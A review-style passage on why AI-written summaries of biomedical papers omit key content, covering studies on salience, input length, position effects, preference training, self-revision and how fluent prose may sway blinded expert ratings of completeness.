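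Null results, such as dulaglutide's lack of effect on body mass index, are easily left out of summaries because authors often play them down. Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, tested whether three OpenAI models could help detect *spin*, reporting that misleads readers about how well a treatment works. They used 250 cancer trials, each with a single primary endpoint, the outcome that decides whether a trial has succeeded. A model given only the authors' conclusions classified some failed trials as successful. Those conclusions tended to omit the result for the primary endpoint or to emphasise improvements in a subgroup. A summary based on such a conclusion could easily repeat the omission. But the models in this study classified trials instead of summarising them, so how often this happens remains unknown.

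The case for expecting AI summaries to omit harms is also indirect. One reason is that many abstracts leave harms out, and models may imitate those abstracts. The articles can be part of the problem too, because trials analyse harms inconsistently and sometimes give doctors too little information about them. A summary may also cover harms with a single reassuring word, as LLaMA 3.3 did with "safe".

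### Procedural detail and limitations

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) shows in more detail what models leave out when they read whole papers. Researchers in Johannesburg chose 24 papers about whether a virus resembling one that causes mammary tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in people. In November 2025, they gave four models each full paper with a long questionnaire. For each paper, three of the seven specialists in the study answered the questions that needed expert knowledge.

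The researchers then compared 75 long answers from each model with the three experts' combined answers. The questions covered topics like the paper's relevance, its limitations and the most important features of its methods. The table shows how many of the 75 answers had each kind of difference.

| Model | Omissions | Hallucinations or distortions | Additions that the paper supported |
|---|---|---|---|
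| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68 | 0 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 | 2 | 62 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 0 | 62 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 66 | 7 | 62 |

Of the models' 75 answers, 68 left out information that at least one of the three experts had included. This is a strict standard, because each model had to match three people at once. The experts' answers overlapped with each other about as much as with the models' answers, so an expert held to the same standard would probably have had omissions in most answers too. Most of the models' omissions were minor and reflected a different choice of emphasis. In most answers, the models also made points that the paper supported and no expert had mentioned.

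The more important omissions were in answers about methods and limitations. Models often did not comment on the sample size or name the country where the study took place, and they were less likely than experts to point out possible errors or missing information. A small sample is a serious limitation, so a summary that doesn't mention it can make the evidence look stronger than it is.

On other procedural details, the models were more thorough than the experts. They tended to describe the exact controls and laboratory steps, and they added limitations that took some background knowledge to recognise, such as the decay of genetic material in preserved tissue, which can make a virus harder to detect. Occasionally a model identified a pivotal point that all three experts had missed. However, each question specified what to look for. If asked only for a summary, the same model might leave out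 the controls, the limitations or both.

The four models also tended to omit the same things. Their answers overlapped with each other significantly more than the experts' answers did, so a second model may fill fewer gaps than a second expert would.

The study describes two omissions as the most severe. In each, all three experts thought a paper helped satisfy a criterion for showing that a microbe causes cancer, but GPT-5 in one case and GPT-5 Nano in the other disagreed. The researchers considered the models' reasoning valid and stricter than the experts', so these cases look more like differences of judgement than missing information.

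Procedural detail matters to readers who want to judge a trial's quality. *Zero shot interpretable biomedical literature appraisal* (2026) reports that GPT-4o appraised trials about as well as specially trained models when it had the full text. With only the title and abstract, the GPT models' correlation with the correct answers fell to 0.1 or less, where 0 is no better than guessing. A summary that contains only what an abstract would is therefore likely to be a poor basis for appraisal, even if it reports the findings well.

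### Contradictions, tables and figures

The Johannesburg questionnaire also asked whether each paper contradicted itself. A clinician-scientist in training had found 13 contradictions, including one about which mice a paper had used. When the models read the full papers, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found only one of the 13, and the other two models found none. Gemini 2.5 Pro also found three real contradictions that the human reader had missed, and GPT-5 found five.

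The results were very different when the models received only the passages, tables or figures that contained each contradiction. GPT-5 found 12 of the 13 contradictions, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 11 and GPT-5 Nano found 9. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no results because of a technical problem. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found one contradiction that required reading an image of a laboratory gel.

The researchers attribute the earlier failures to limits on how much text the models can take in at once (their context windows). But each model could take in at least 128,000 tokens, far more than a typical paper contains, so the models seem to have had trouble finding two conflicting details in a long text. The isolated passages also made the task easier by narrowing where the models had to look. Because every passage contained a contradiction, the test couldn't measure how often the models would report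 one where none existed.

Most of these contradictions hardly affected the papers' reliability. They still matter for summaries, because a model that reports only one of two conflicting numbers hides the conflict from the reader.

The evidence on tables and figures is weaker still. The human reader had found four errors in how papers presented their results. At least one model caught a miscalculated percentage, but none caught the two faulty Venn diagrams or the wrong label in a table. Four errors are too few for a meaningful rate, and a model can miss a wrong label and still report the table's main finding. These results therefore don't show how often AI summaries omit findings that appear only in tables, such as the kidney injuries.

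### Finding flaws on request

The Johannesburg researchers concluded that the models were still weak at appraising methods. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) had similarly found that models could recognise what trials reported well but could not reliably detect missing information or flawed methods.

By October 2026, newer models were outperforming people at a related task, finding errors planted in reports of clinical trials. A team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California extended a 2008 study in which 607 peer reviewers read such reports without knowing about the errors. The reviewers had found about 27% of them, according to Geekweek's Polish-language *AI Checked Medical Studies. Are People No Longer Needed?* The 15 models in the new test found between 53% and 96%, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in first place.

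The models might have seen the 2008 manuscripts in training. To reduce this risk, the team prepared a second set from trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error, according to the Russian-language *Large Language Models Outdid People at Detecting Methodological Errors in Clinical Trials* (Gomenyuk, 2026). Opus 5.5 found 99% of the errors in the newer papers. Two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, graded the reviews with the reviewers' identities hidden. They might still have favoured a related model's writing style, but a fixed list of correct answers left little room for this.

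Three differences could explain why these findings diverge. Opus 5.5 is about a year newer than the models in the Johannesburg study. Its task was also narrower, because as a reviewer it looked for flaws, while the earlier models had to answer dozens of questions about each paper at once. The planted errors were serious faults in a trial's design or conduct, such as a flawed procedure for assigning patients to treatments, whereas many of the contradictions in the Johannesburg papers were small.

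Other recent comparisons of AI and human reviews have mixed results. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026), King and Worthington report that AI reviews beat those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. They also cite two studies with conflicting findings. At *BMJ Open*, human reviewers of 119 articles raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. At a cardiology journal, two blinded editors rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher than human reviews on five of seven criteria.

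A checklist can make even an older model fairly thorough. In *Large Language Models for Structured Critical Appraisal of Randomized Controlled Trials*, Olsson (2026) compared how GPT-4o and two second-year medical students appraised 12 trials using a standard list of questions. Two specialists graded the anonymised results and found no significant difference in completeness (p = 0.84). With only two students and 12 trials, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

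In all these tests, the models were asked for an appraisal or a review. A model that could find every flaw in a paper may still leave all criticism out of a summary. Rust's result therefore shows that the best models can recognise a badly run trial, but not whether their summaries would include a warning about it.

### Minor and serious omissions

A count of omissions gives a missing country the same weight as a missing harm. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) offer a way to think about the difference in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*. They asked scientists to check AI answers to questions about the scientists' own papers. Three experts, who also co-wrote the study, helped sort the errors in 68 answers into 20 patterns under seven headings. Ten other scientists then tried out the scheme.

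In one case, an AI was asked how engineers had tested a set of microphones before putting it into service. It correctly reported that 8 of the 185 microphones had needed replacing, but left out the main test. The expert called the answer "accurate but incomplete" and explained that the omission was serious because most of the lessons for improving the equipment had come from that test.

*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) uses a scale for clinical trials that similarly separates minor omissions from material ones. A summary scores 3 if it has no fault, 2 if it has a minor fault, such as a small omission that does not materially mislead, and 1 if it has a clear fault, such as a material omission.

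Together, these suggest that an omission is serious if the missing point would change what the reader concludes or does. For the heart-failure trial, omitting a slight fall in blood pressure is probably minor, while omitting the kidney injuries or the age restriction is serious. Omitting the reduced dose for patients with weak kidneys is serious if the reader is a doctor about to prescribe the drug, but not if the reader is a health economist. Researchers should therefore state whom a summary is for before they grade its omissions. By the same standard, the missing countries in the Johannesburg answers were mostly minor, while a missing comment on a very small sample could be serious.

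The ten scientists noticed incomplete answers without help, and the scheme seemed more useful for drawing their attention to subtle hallucinations and faulty citations. However, the scientists had written the papers and already knew what belonged in the answers, so omissions may be harder to spot for graders reading someone else's paper.

### Whether omission is the main failure

In the Johannesburg study, omissions far outnumbered hallucinations for every model, and medical graders had earlier found more omissions than errors in GPT-3's summaries of trials. Williams's results suggest the opposite. He had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and organisations that pay for healthcare. One annotator scored a sample of 51 summaries from 1 to 3 on six qualities.

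Unsupported claims were the worst problem, with an average score of 1.55, so at least 45% of the outputs must have scored 1, the mark for a clear violation. Factual accuracy had the second-lowest average of the six, at 2.29. Outcome coverage, which includes the absence of key omissions, scored higher than that. Selective reporting averaged 2.71. Williams interprets this as a tendency to present results favourably, but at least 71% of the outputs must have received full marks on selective reporting.

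The models in this test had much less to omit. They read seven fields from each trial's entry in a public registry, including a brief summary, the primary outcomes and the results, and wrote 150 to 200 words. None of the fields was for adverse events, so a summary could leave out a harm only if the entry mentioned it elsewhere. The models also had to make a short technical record useful to three audiences, which may have encouraged them to add explanations.

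The two studies also treat added material differently. The Johannesburg researchers counted the remark about decaying genetic material in the models' favour because the paper supported it. Under Williams's rule, a similar remark could count as an unsupported claim, even if it was true, if the registry entry did not mention the problem. The Johannesburg researchers counted an omission whenever a model failed to make a point that any of three experts had made. Their study was strict about omissions and Williams's was strict about unsupported claims, and each found that failure to be the more common one.

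In summaries of full papers, omission is still probably the more common failure, because a long article contains far more than a short summary can hold and the stronger models in Johannesburg produced no fabrications in 75 answers. When the source is a short record and the reader needs explanation, unsupported claims may be the greater danger. Williams's figures are too uncertain to show how much greater, because they come from a single annotator and no agreement with a second has been reported.

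## Why language models leave key content out

A 250-word summary has to omit most of a long paper, so the length limit explains why coverage is low. It doesn't explain why a model would omit a kidney injury and keep something less useful. The best-supported explanation is that models prioritize different information than doctors do. The evidence is weaker for the other proposed causes: a finding's position in the text, the text's length, reuse of the source's wording, and training that rewards text people like to read.

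### Too little room

Suppose experts list 30 key points in a paper and someone asks for a 250-word summary. If each point takes about 20 words, the summary can fit only 12 complete points, so it must omit the other 18 and its coverage can't exceed 40%. Covering all 30 would take about 600 words. A 250-word summary with 30% coverage has therefore reached three-quarters of the maximum for its length.

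If a summary has room for 12 of an article's 30 points, its usefulness depends on which 12 the model chooses. Suppose that 8 of the 30 would change a reader's decision. The summary could include all eight or none of them, and its coverage would be 40% either way. Choosing 12 points at random would include about three of the eight on average.

The figure of 20 words per point isn't fixed, because some models write more densely than others. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (Trienes et al., 2025) compared 200-word summaries of trial abstracts. At similar lengths, GPT-4o's summaries contained 81% of the content the study checked for and Llama 3.1's contained 71%. The abstracts averaged 290 words, so both models lost content even when they could have kept about two-thirds of the text. All the models in the study tended to write less than the limit allowed,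 although the newer ones came closer to it.

Length doesn't explain the human lead in informativeness, since the human summaries that Liu and colleagues tested were shorter than the models'.

### What models treat as important

Researchers call the importance of a piece of information its *salience*. To infer what models treat as salient, Trienes and colleagues asked 13 models, none newer than August 2024, to summarise the same documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. They assumed that a model given less space first drops the content it treats as least important. The biomedical documents were the abstracts of 200 randomised trials, so the models did not have to pick out information from a full paper.

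GPT-4o drafted questions that summaries of trials typically answer, such as which treatment the study tested, and the researchers merged duplicates, leaving 21. A second model answered each question from the abstract and split the answer into separate claims. A program then measured the share of those claims in each summary. The models treat the questions that even very short summaries answer as most important.

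Even ten-word summaries included the study's topic and the condition it treated. The study design and statistical significance appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. Only 26% of the abstracts reported adverse effects, but the summaries of those abstracts included them fairly consistently, which is better than the previous section might suggest. This doesn't show that models would also keep harms that appear only in a table of the full article.

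Three physicians rated each question's importance from 1 to 5. The table compares some of their average ratings with the weight the questions received in AI summaries, converted to the same scale.

| Question about the trial | Weight in AI summaries | Physicians' rating |
|---|---|---|
| What was the main outcome? | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| What was the main treatment? | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| How did the treated and control groups compare? | 3.2 | 5.0 |
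| Which results were statistically significant? | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| How did the researchers select and divide the participants? | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| What does the study imply or recommend? | 4.6 | 2.0 |

The summaries gave the study's recommendations as much weight as its main outcome, while one physician thought readers should draw such conclusions themselves. The researchers picked these questions as illustrations, which may exaggerate the disagreement. But a summary that keeps the recommendation and drops the comparison between groups would have much the same fault as the overgeneralised summaries Peters and Chin-Yee found.

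Over all 21 questions, the correlation between the models' choices and the physicians' ratings averaged 0.25, compared with 0.46 among the physicians themselves. Randomly selected text of the same length had a correlation of 0.31, so the models matched the physicians no better than chance. These figures are rough because, with 21 questions, a correlation has to reach about 0.43 to be clearly different from zero, and three physicians can't represent the whole profession. The physicians also rated the questions in general rather than writing summaries, so their ratings may differ from what they would have included.

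The models' choices were consistent. When a model summarised the same abstracts five times, its ranking of the questions hardly changed (a correlation of 0.98). Models from different companies agreed with each other about as much as models from the same company did. Combining several summaries may therefore recover less missing content than expected, because all of them are likely to omit the same points.

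One result suggests that models can recognise important content that they leave out of their summaries. When Trienes and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate the 21 questions directly, its ratings correlated with the physicians' at 0.56, compared with 0.24 for the choices in its summaries. Part of the improvement may come from the instructions, which closely followed the ones the physicians received. If models have this knowledge, asking them to list the main claims before writing should help. Liu and colleagues tried this with newer models, and it helped only slightly.

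Training a model on experts' choices is a more direct way to test whether salience is the problem. Lin and colleagues trained OmitEHR on doctors' past summaries. It predicted doctors' choices on new admissions better than every system they compared it with, including a general language model asked to judge importance. Doctors' priorities are therefore regular enough to learn, and a general model doesn't fully reproduce them from instructions alone. It's still unclear whether the same holds for research papers, because hospital notes are a very different kind of text.

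### Where the finding appears

Language models sometimes use information in the middle of a long input less than information near the start or end. Researchers call this being "lost in the middle". It could matter for research papers, since the methods and detailed results are usually in the middle.

In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in summaries by six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The summarized texts included 100 biomedical papers from PubMed, which averaged about 2,850 words and were each divided into five sections. A program scored how well each section supported each summary sentence, and the researchers assigned the sentence to the section that supported it best. Sentences assigned to the middle sections were less faithful than those assigned to the beginning or end, so faithfulness followed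 a U-shaped curve.

However, that curve measures how faithful the summaries are, not what they leave out. In an appendix, the researchers also measured how much the summaries drew on each section, which is closer to measuring coverage. The summaries drew most on either the beginning and end of the text or just the beginning. A good human summary might do the same, since the introduction gives the question and the conclusion gives the answer, so a U-shaped curve alone can't separate the effect of a section's position from the effect of its content.

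To separate the two, Wan and colleagues moved the part of each text most similar to a reference summary to the beginning, middle or end, then scored the faithfulness of GPT-4o's summaries out of 100.

| Source texts | Most important part first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers from PubMed | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| Papers from the arXiv archive | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Sets of news articles | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
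| Sets of scientific abstracts | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| Sets of 100 artificial documents | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

Wan and colleagues conclude that models are less faithful when important material is in the middle. Their results show this for news articles and sets of abstracts, but for research papers the middle position scored slightly higher than the other two. The differences for papers are small enough to be noise, and the papers were short by biomedical standards. Still, this experiment doesn't support the idea that GPT-4o overlooked findings in a paper because they were in the middle.

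Telling the model which part to focus on had mixed results. For the arXiv papers, telling it to pay special attention to the middle improved faithfulness there. For the PubMed papers, telling it to focus on the beginning improved faithfulness in the middle the most.

Newer models may be less affected by where a fact appears in a text. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers hid a fact in a long text and measured the probability that Hunyuan-A13B gave to the correct answer when asked about it. With inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model did worst when the fact was between 30% and 80% of the way through. Further training on long texts reduced this weakness considerably. However, the average eLife article is just under 16,000 tokens long, and finding a requested fact is easier than deciding which facts belong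 in a summary.

### How much the model has to read

Long inputs may cause omissions no matter where in the paper the important finding appears. In the most recent evidence on summaries, Liu and colleagues found that the human lead in informativeness grew with the length of the paper. The Johannesburg models had trouble finding contradictions in whole papers, which also suggests that length is a problem.

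*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment on a different task. The researchers built MedEvidence, a set of 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with one treatment as with another. The models received the studies behind the review's conclusion and chose from five answers, including "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data". Of the 329 studies, 114 were available in full, and the models saw only the abstracts of the rest.

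The 25 models dated from 2025 or earlier. DeepSeek V3 did best, at 62%, followed by GPT-4.1 at 60%. Neither matched the best human expert, who had limited time. Accuracy tended to fall as the input grew, even though all but two of the models could take in at least 80% of the questions' source material at once. Evidently, a model that can take in a whole text won't necessarily use it well.

But longer inputs may also have been harder because they often contained more studies, which could have conflicting findings. DeepSeek V3 answered 92% of questions correctly when every study on its own supported the right answer, and only 41% when none did. Polzak and colleagues used DeepSeek V3 to decide which studies supported the right answer, which probably widened that gap. Shuffling the studies made no significant difference for the best models, which is further evidence against position as the main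 problem.

MedEvidence tests whether models can draw the right conclusions from several studies, not how well they summarize, so its accuracy figures don't measure how much key content a summary includes. A model can read every relevant result and still answer a question wrongly because it weighs the results badly. The same model might report all the results in a summary and still not reach the right conclusion.

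### Reusing the source's words

A model that stays close to the source's wording might also stay close to its emphasis. Even with the whole paper, it could rely on the abstract, which already condenses the main findings. The summary would then leave out whatever the abstract leaves out, including harms.

Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, measured how closely models follow a source's wording. Some review journals ask authors to explain in a sentence what each of the most important papers in their reference lists contributed. Lyu and Ke collected 35,626 of these comments, mostly on biological and medical papers, and paired each with the paper's abstract in a dataset called BiomedTLDR. They then gave five open models the abstracts, along with five examples and a target length, and asked for similar comments.

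In the human comments, 46% of the words did not appear in the abstract, compared with 33% to 40% for the models. Two of the models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss, also followed the abstract's order more closely, moving from background to results to conclusions.

This is good evidence that these models borrowed more wording, but it only weakly supports the idea that borrowing causes omissions. The human writers may have read the full papers, so some of their new words could describe content that the models never received. The models' comments were also longer than the human ones, and four of the five models went well over the target length. On several automatic measures, the best models' comments were about as similar to a human comment as two human comments on the same paper were to each other. These models seem to have picked out much the same content as the human writers but phrased it less freely.

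Models also borrow wording when they summarize whole articles. In *Divide-Prompt-Refine* (Lin, Menke and colleagues, 2026), a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote abstracts from the full text. About 40% of the two-word sequences in its abstracts did not appear in the article, compared with 50% in the authors' own abstracts. The model could not have relied on an abstract, because its task was to write one for articles that lack them.

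Models given a complete paper may copy the abstract's choice of what to include, but the evidence here doesn't establish that they do. Researchers could test this by having a model summarize the same papers with and without their abstracts, then counting how many of the key points found only in the body each summary includes. If the summaries included more of those points when the abstract was missing, the abstract would be causing the model to omit some of them; if the number stayed the same, the omissions would have to have another cause.

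### Training that rewards pleasing text

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further. In one common method, raters compare pairs of answers, and the training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. If most raters don't read the paper being summarised, they can't tell what a summary omits, so the training will reward smooth writing and rarely penalise omissions. A qualifier such as "only in patients under 75" might even lower a summary's rating, because it makes the sentence longer and the finding less impressive.

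A model trained to sound certain could well leave out limitations and confidence intervals, but the evidence for this is indirect. Polzak and colleagues found that models tended not to choose "uncertain effect" in MedEvidence and often gave a more definite answer instead. They cite earlier research in which training on human preferences made models more overconfident. Neither finding shows that such training causes models to omit limitations or confidence intervals from summaries.

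Lyu and Ke's results fit the theory badly. By a standard formula based on word and sentence length, the human comments required about 15 years of schooling, the original abstracts about 16, and the models' comments between 18 and 24. If training pushed these models towards easy reading, the effect did not show in this task. However, the formula doesn't measure whether text flows well, and people may prefer technical prose that sounds authoritative. Lyu and Ke also instructed the models to act as expert scientific assistants, which may have encouraged jargon.

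A convincing test would have the same model summarize the same papers, under the same length limit, before and after preference training, and count the key points covered each time. It could also compare raters who check a list of key points with raters who see only the summaries. Until someone does this, the theory is a reason to check polished summaries for omissions, but it remains an untested explanation for them.

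### Summarising one section at a time

If long inputs cause omissions, splitting the paper and summarising each part should help. It should also help if models leave out certain kinds of content, because the methods and results each get a separate summary. Divide-Prompt-Refine takes this approach. A program labels each paragraph as background, objective, methods, results, conclusions or other, based on its first sentence. The language model summarises the paragraphs under each label separately, then rewrites the combined summaries as one text.

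The researchers prepared 46,309 articles and tested the method on a tenth of them. They chose a mix of article types similar to that found among articles without abstracts, which include many case reports, editorials and letters. The method scored 0.762 on AlignScore, an automatic measure of how well a source supports a text. Older summarisation models scored between 0.511 and 0.720.

Splitting the paper may not have caused the improvement, because the older models differed in many other ways. Cutting the paper into six roughly equal pieces worked almost as well as sorting the paragraphs by function (0.756). Sorting them by section heading was much worse (0.636). All three versions of the method split the paper, so comparing them can't show whether splitting is better than giving the same model the whole text.

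The researchers measured what share of the medical concepts in the original abstract also appeared in the new one. Divide-Prompt-Refine retained 27% of them, and the older models retained 31% to 36%. This was the closest they came to measuring coverage of key points, since their "coverage" score measures how much of the summary's wording overlaps with the article.

Relative to article length, its abstracts were also about half as long as the author-written ones, and the researchers warn that abstracts this short may leave out secondary findings and caveats. But brevity doesn't fully explain the omissions, because one of the older models condensed its articles nearly as much and still kept 31% of the concepts.

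More elaborate instructions made the summaries worse. The basic prompt for the results section told the model to prioritise key findings and data. A more detailed prompt, adapted from a journal's guidelines for authors, asked for research designs, sample sizes, p-values and confidence intervals, which summaries tend to lack. Yet with this prompt AlignScore fell from 0.762 to 0.642, and the share of medical concepts retained fell slightly, from 27% to 25%. A prompt with a more formal structure lowered AlignScore to 0.630. Adding a list of important medical terms to the detailed prompt did not reverse the decline.

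The researchers suspect that the long instructions distracted the model from the article. The detailed prompts also led to more rewording, which might have lowered the automatic score without making the summaries less accurate, and no human graders checked the output. The model had only 3 billion parameters, so it is a poor guide to how Claude Fable 5.2 would handle a detailed request. The result is a good reason to test a long prompt before relying on it, but not a good reason to avoid asking large models for sample sizes or harms.

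Splitting a text before summarising it does not always help. Wan and colleagues tested two ways of doing this with GPT-4o, and both produced less faithful summaries than a single plain request in every collection they tested. In the first, the model summarised each part separately and then merged the summaries. In the second, it read the parts in order and updated one summary as it went, but it tended either to keep its early summary or to replace it with material from the last part. Each merging step also has a length limit, so a harm included in the summary of the results section can still be left out of the final version.

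### Asking the model to check its own summary

Asking a model to revise its summary tests whether it can identify its own omissions. If it leaves out kidney injuries but adds them when asked what is missing, it could already find them, and the omission came from how it selected content for the first draft.

*LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates summary revision. A model writes a summary, then rates it from 1 to 5 for clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, briefly explaining each rating. If any rating is below 4, the model uses the explanations to write a new version. It repeats this up to three times, and the system keeps the best-rated version. The coverage rating is an AI judge's assessment of completeness, not a count of key points.

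By that measure, revision made almost no difference on average. Summaries of PubMed papers averaged 4.22 both before and after, and no collection improved by more than 0.4%. Among the few summaries with low initial ratings, coverage rose from 3.33 to 4.00 for PubMed papers and from 3.00 to 4.17 for *Daily Mail* articles. The two PubMed results can be consistent only if fewer than one in a hundred PubMed summaries had low initial ratings.

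Even those gains may be partly illusory. Ratings vary from one attempt to the next, so summaries picked for their low ratings tend to score higher the second time, whether or not they have improved. Keeping the best-rated of several versions raises the score further.

Human judges saw a much bigger improvement. Graduate students in computer science compared original and revised summaries of 90 news articles, scientific papers and patents, without knowing which was which. They preferred the revised version for coverage in 97% of comparisons, for accuracy in 62% and for clarity in 46%. The paper gives the number of evaluators as three in one place and 29 in another, though its count of 267 judgements on 89 documents is consistent with three.

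These results suggest that models can restore missing content when they revise, though readability doesn't necessarily improve. But the students chose between whole summaries and did not check them against lists of key points, so they could have chosen a version as having better coverage just because it was longer. They also had no biomedical training and might not have noticed a missing subgroup result. Liu and colleagues found only a slight benefit when newer models revised their own summaries.

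The students' strong preference is also hard to reconcile with the nearly unchanged AI ratings. The AI judge may have failed to detect omissions that people could see. In a separate part of the study, AI ratings of coverage had almost no correlation with human judgements on long government reports. The two agreed more closely on scientific papers, where a majority vote of three models reached a correlation of 0.53. LLM-ReSum revises a summary only after a low rating, so if the judge doesn't detect that the kidney injuries are missing, they will be missing from the final version too.

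## How fluent writing affects blinded expert ratings of completeness

Human experts can also overlook what a summary lacks. A cardiologist who gives a summary 4 out of 5 for completeness may have looked for every important finding, or she may have just liked the way it reads. Hiding the author's identity from her doesn't rule out the second possibility, because she still reads the prose. Psychologists have known for a century that a good impression of one quality can raise ratings of others. It is less certain that fluent writing raises completeness ratings of biomedical summaries. The closest studies did not give experts the same content in better and worse prose, and in some of them experts clearly judged prose and content separately.

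### How an expert arrives at a score

Suppose the cardiologist is rating the summary of the invented heart-failure trial. She reads as much of the article as she has time for, and then the summary. She can tell at once that the summary is well written, but to judge its completeness she has to compare it with what she remembers of the article. Then she has to score it, usually without any rule for how many missing findings separate a 4 from a 3.

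If the rater skimmed the article, she may have no list of her own of what the summary should include. She then learns what the article covered from the summary itself, so the summary seems complete. If she read carefully, she may remember kidney injuries reported in the article so well that she doesn't notice the summary never mentions them, much as writers overlook missing words in their own drafts. Smooth sentences give her no reason to slow down and go back to the article, as clumsy ones might. If she hesitates between a 3 and a 4, her general impression of the text may decide the rating.

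This account is an inference from what the task requires, and confirming it would take close observation of graders at work. But the conditions in published studies push graders towards relying on memory and impression. In *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* (Parkington, Joseph and colleagues, 2026), four researchers read ten articles in depth and then rated 47 summaries of them. Even after this unusually thorough preparation, a grader on the fortieth summary still has to remember which of ten similar articles reported what.

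Some graders rate completeness without seeing the article. In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), 69 people with a background in machine learning rated research abstracts for clarity, comprehensiveness and other qualities, seeing only each paper's title and abstract. Several noticed that an abstract gave no results or no numbers, but they could not have noticed that a particular finding was missing if they had never heard of it.

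### The halo effect

The *halo effect* is the tendency of a good impression of one quality to raise the scores for others. Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist, described it in 1920 in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*. He found that army officers' ratings of their men for physique, intelligence, leadership and character were more closely correlated than the qualities themselves were likely to be. The officers seemed to have formed a general opinion of each man and let it influence every score.

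A correlation like this isn't proof, because good qualities sometimes do occur together. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson ran a stronger test in *The Halo Effect* (1977). They showed each student one of two filmed interviews with the same college teacher, who was warm in one and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version tended to find his looks and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version tended to find them irritating, although these were the same in both. The students did not think their liking for him had affected these ratings.

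An equivalent test for summaries would keep the facts the same, vary only the quality of the writing, and check whether the completeness ratings changed. Without such a test, a result may be compatible with a halo effect but can't establish one. For example, in *Can AI-Generated Clinical Vignettes in Japanese Be Used Medically and Linguistically?*, GPT-4 wrote case descriptions for 202 diseases, and their scores for medical accuracy and quality of Japanese had a correlation of 0.43. Graders may have let good Japanese raise the medical score, but GPT-4 may also have described some diseases both less accurately and in worse Japanese than others.

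### What blinding removes and what it leaves

Blinding can keep opinions about AI out of the scores only if graders can't tell from the text whether a human or an AI wrote it, and length, layout and style all offer clues. In a collection of 300 texts, *Comparative analysis of text readability and writing styles* reports significant differences between human and AI abstracts on eight of eleven measures. The AI abstracts had longer words and were harder to read by standard formulas, though these formulas don't measure how well a text flows.

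Experts had little trouble recognising early ChatGPT text. In the 2023 paper *Comparisons of Quality, Correctness, and Similarity Between ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Abstracts*, eight experts correctly told ChatGPT's abstracts from human ones in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the abstract's format.

Abstracts by recent models are harder to spot. In *Confidence without consensus?*, Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026) paired the published abstract of each of 15 urology papers with three AI abstracts written from the paper's text, one each by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Eight urologists, seven of them still in training, read all 60 abstracts. They recognised 49% of the AI abstracts. They judged the human abstracts to be human 62% of the time, and Claude's 60% of the time. Confident reviewers were no more accurate than hesitant ones.

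How well graders can identify a summary's source depends on the system and the grader. Parkington and colleagues' raters correctly attributed 81% of the summaries from GPT-5's Deep Research mode to ChatGPT, but mistook 48% of those from its two other modes for human writing. One of the epidemiologists in Colder Carras and colleagues' study recognised nearly every source. Readers can therefore infer little from the word "blinded" in a paper's title about who the graders thought had written the summaries.

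Those beliefs could affect the scores even when they are wrong. Akpinar and colleagues gave their participants three versions of machine-learning abstracts: the original, one that a small Llama model wrote from the full paper, and the original after editing by the same model. Participants who had to guess the author were right in 35 of 98 cases, about what chance would produce with three options. On a scale from −2 to 2, their average ratings for comprehensiveness hardly varied with the true author:

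| Author | Comprehensiveness, by true author | Comprehensiveness, by guessed author |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Human, edited by AI | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| AI | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The ratings varied more with readers' guesses about who had written the abstract. Readers' beliefs about the author may have changed their ratings, but it is equally possible that readers who found an abstract thorough concluded that a person had written it. Only ten guesses were for "AI", so the last figure in the table is especially uncertain.

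The participants' comments suggest a drawback of blinding that researchers seldom discuss. Participants who did not know the author often searched for clues, taking language errors as a possible sign of AI and a conversational tone as a sign of a human writer. Those who knew the author paid more attention to whether the abstract gave evidence for its claims. Akpinar and colleagues used a language model to sort these comments, and one researcher checked the results, so the contrast is suggestive at best. Asking graders to guess the author while they were still scoring may also have encouraged them to look for clues.

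### A readable abstract that leaves out the results

The clearest case of readability and completeness diverging is now historical. In *Can ChatGPT assist authors with abstract writing in medical journals?*, Hwang, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) collected 62 randomised trials from leading journals. They gave the full text of each to the May 2023 versions of ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and told the models to write an abstract following the CONSORT checklist for abstracts. Blinded graders then marked whether each abstract adequately reported each of 18 items, and chose the most readable abstract for each trial.

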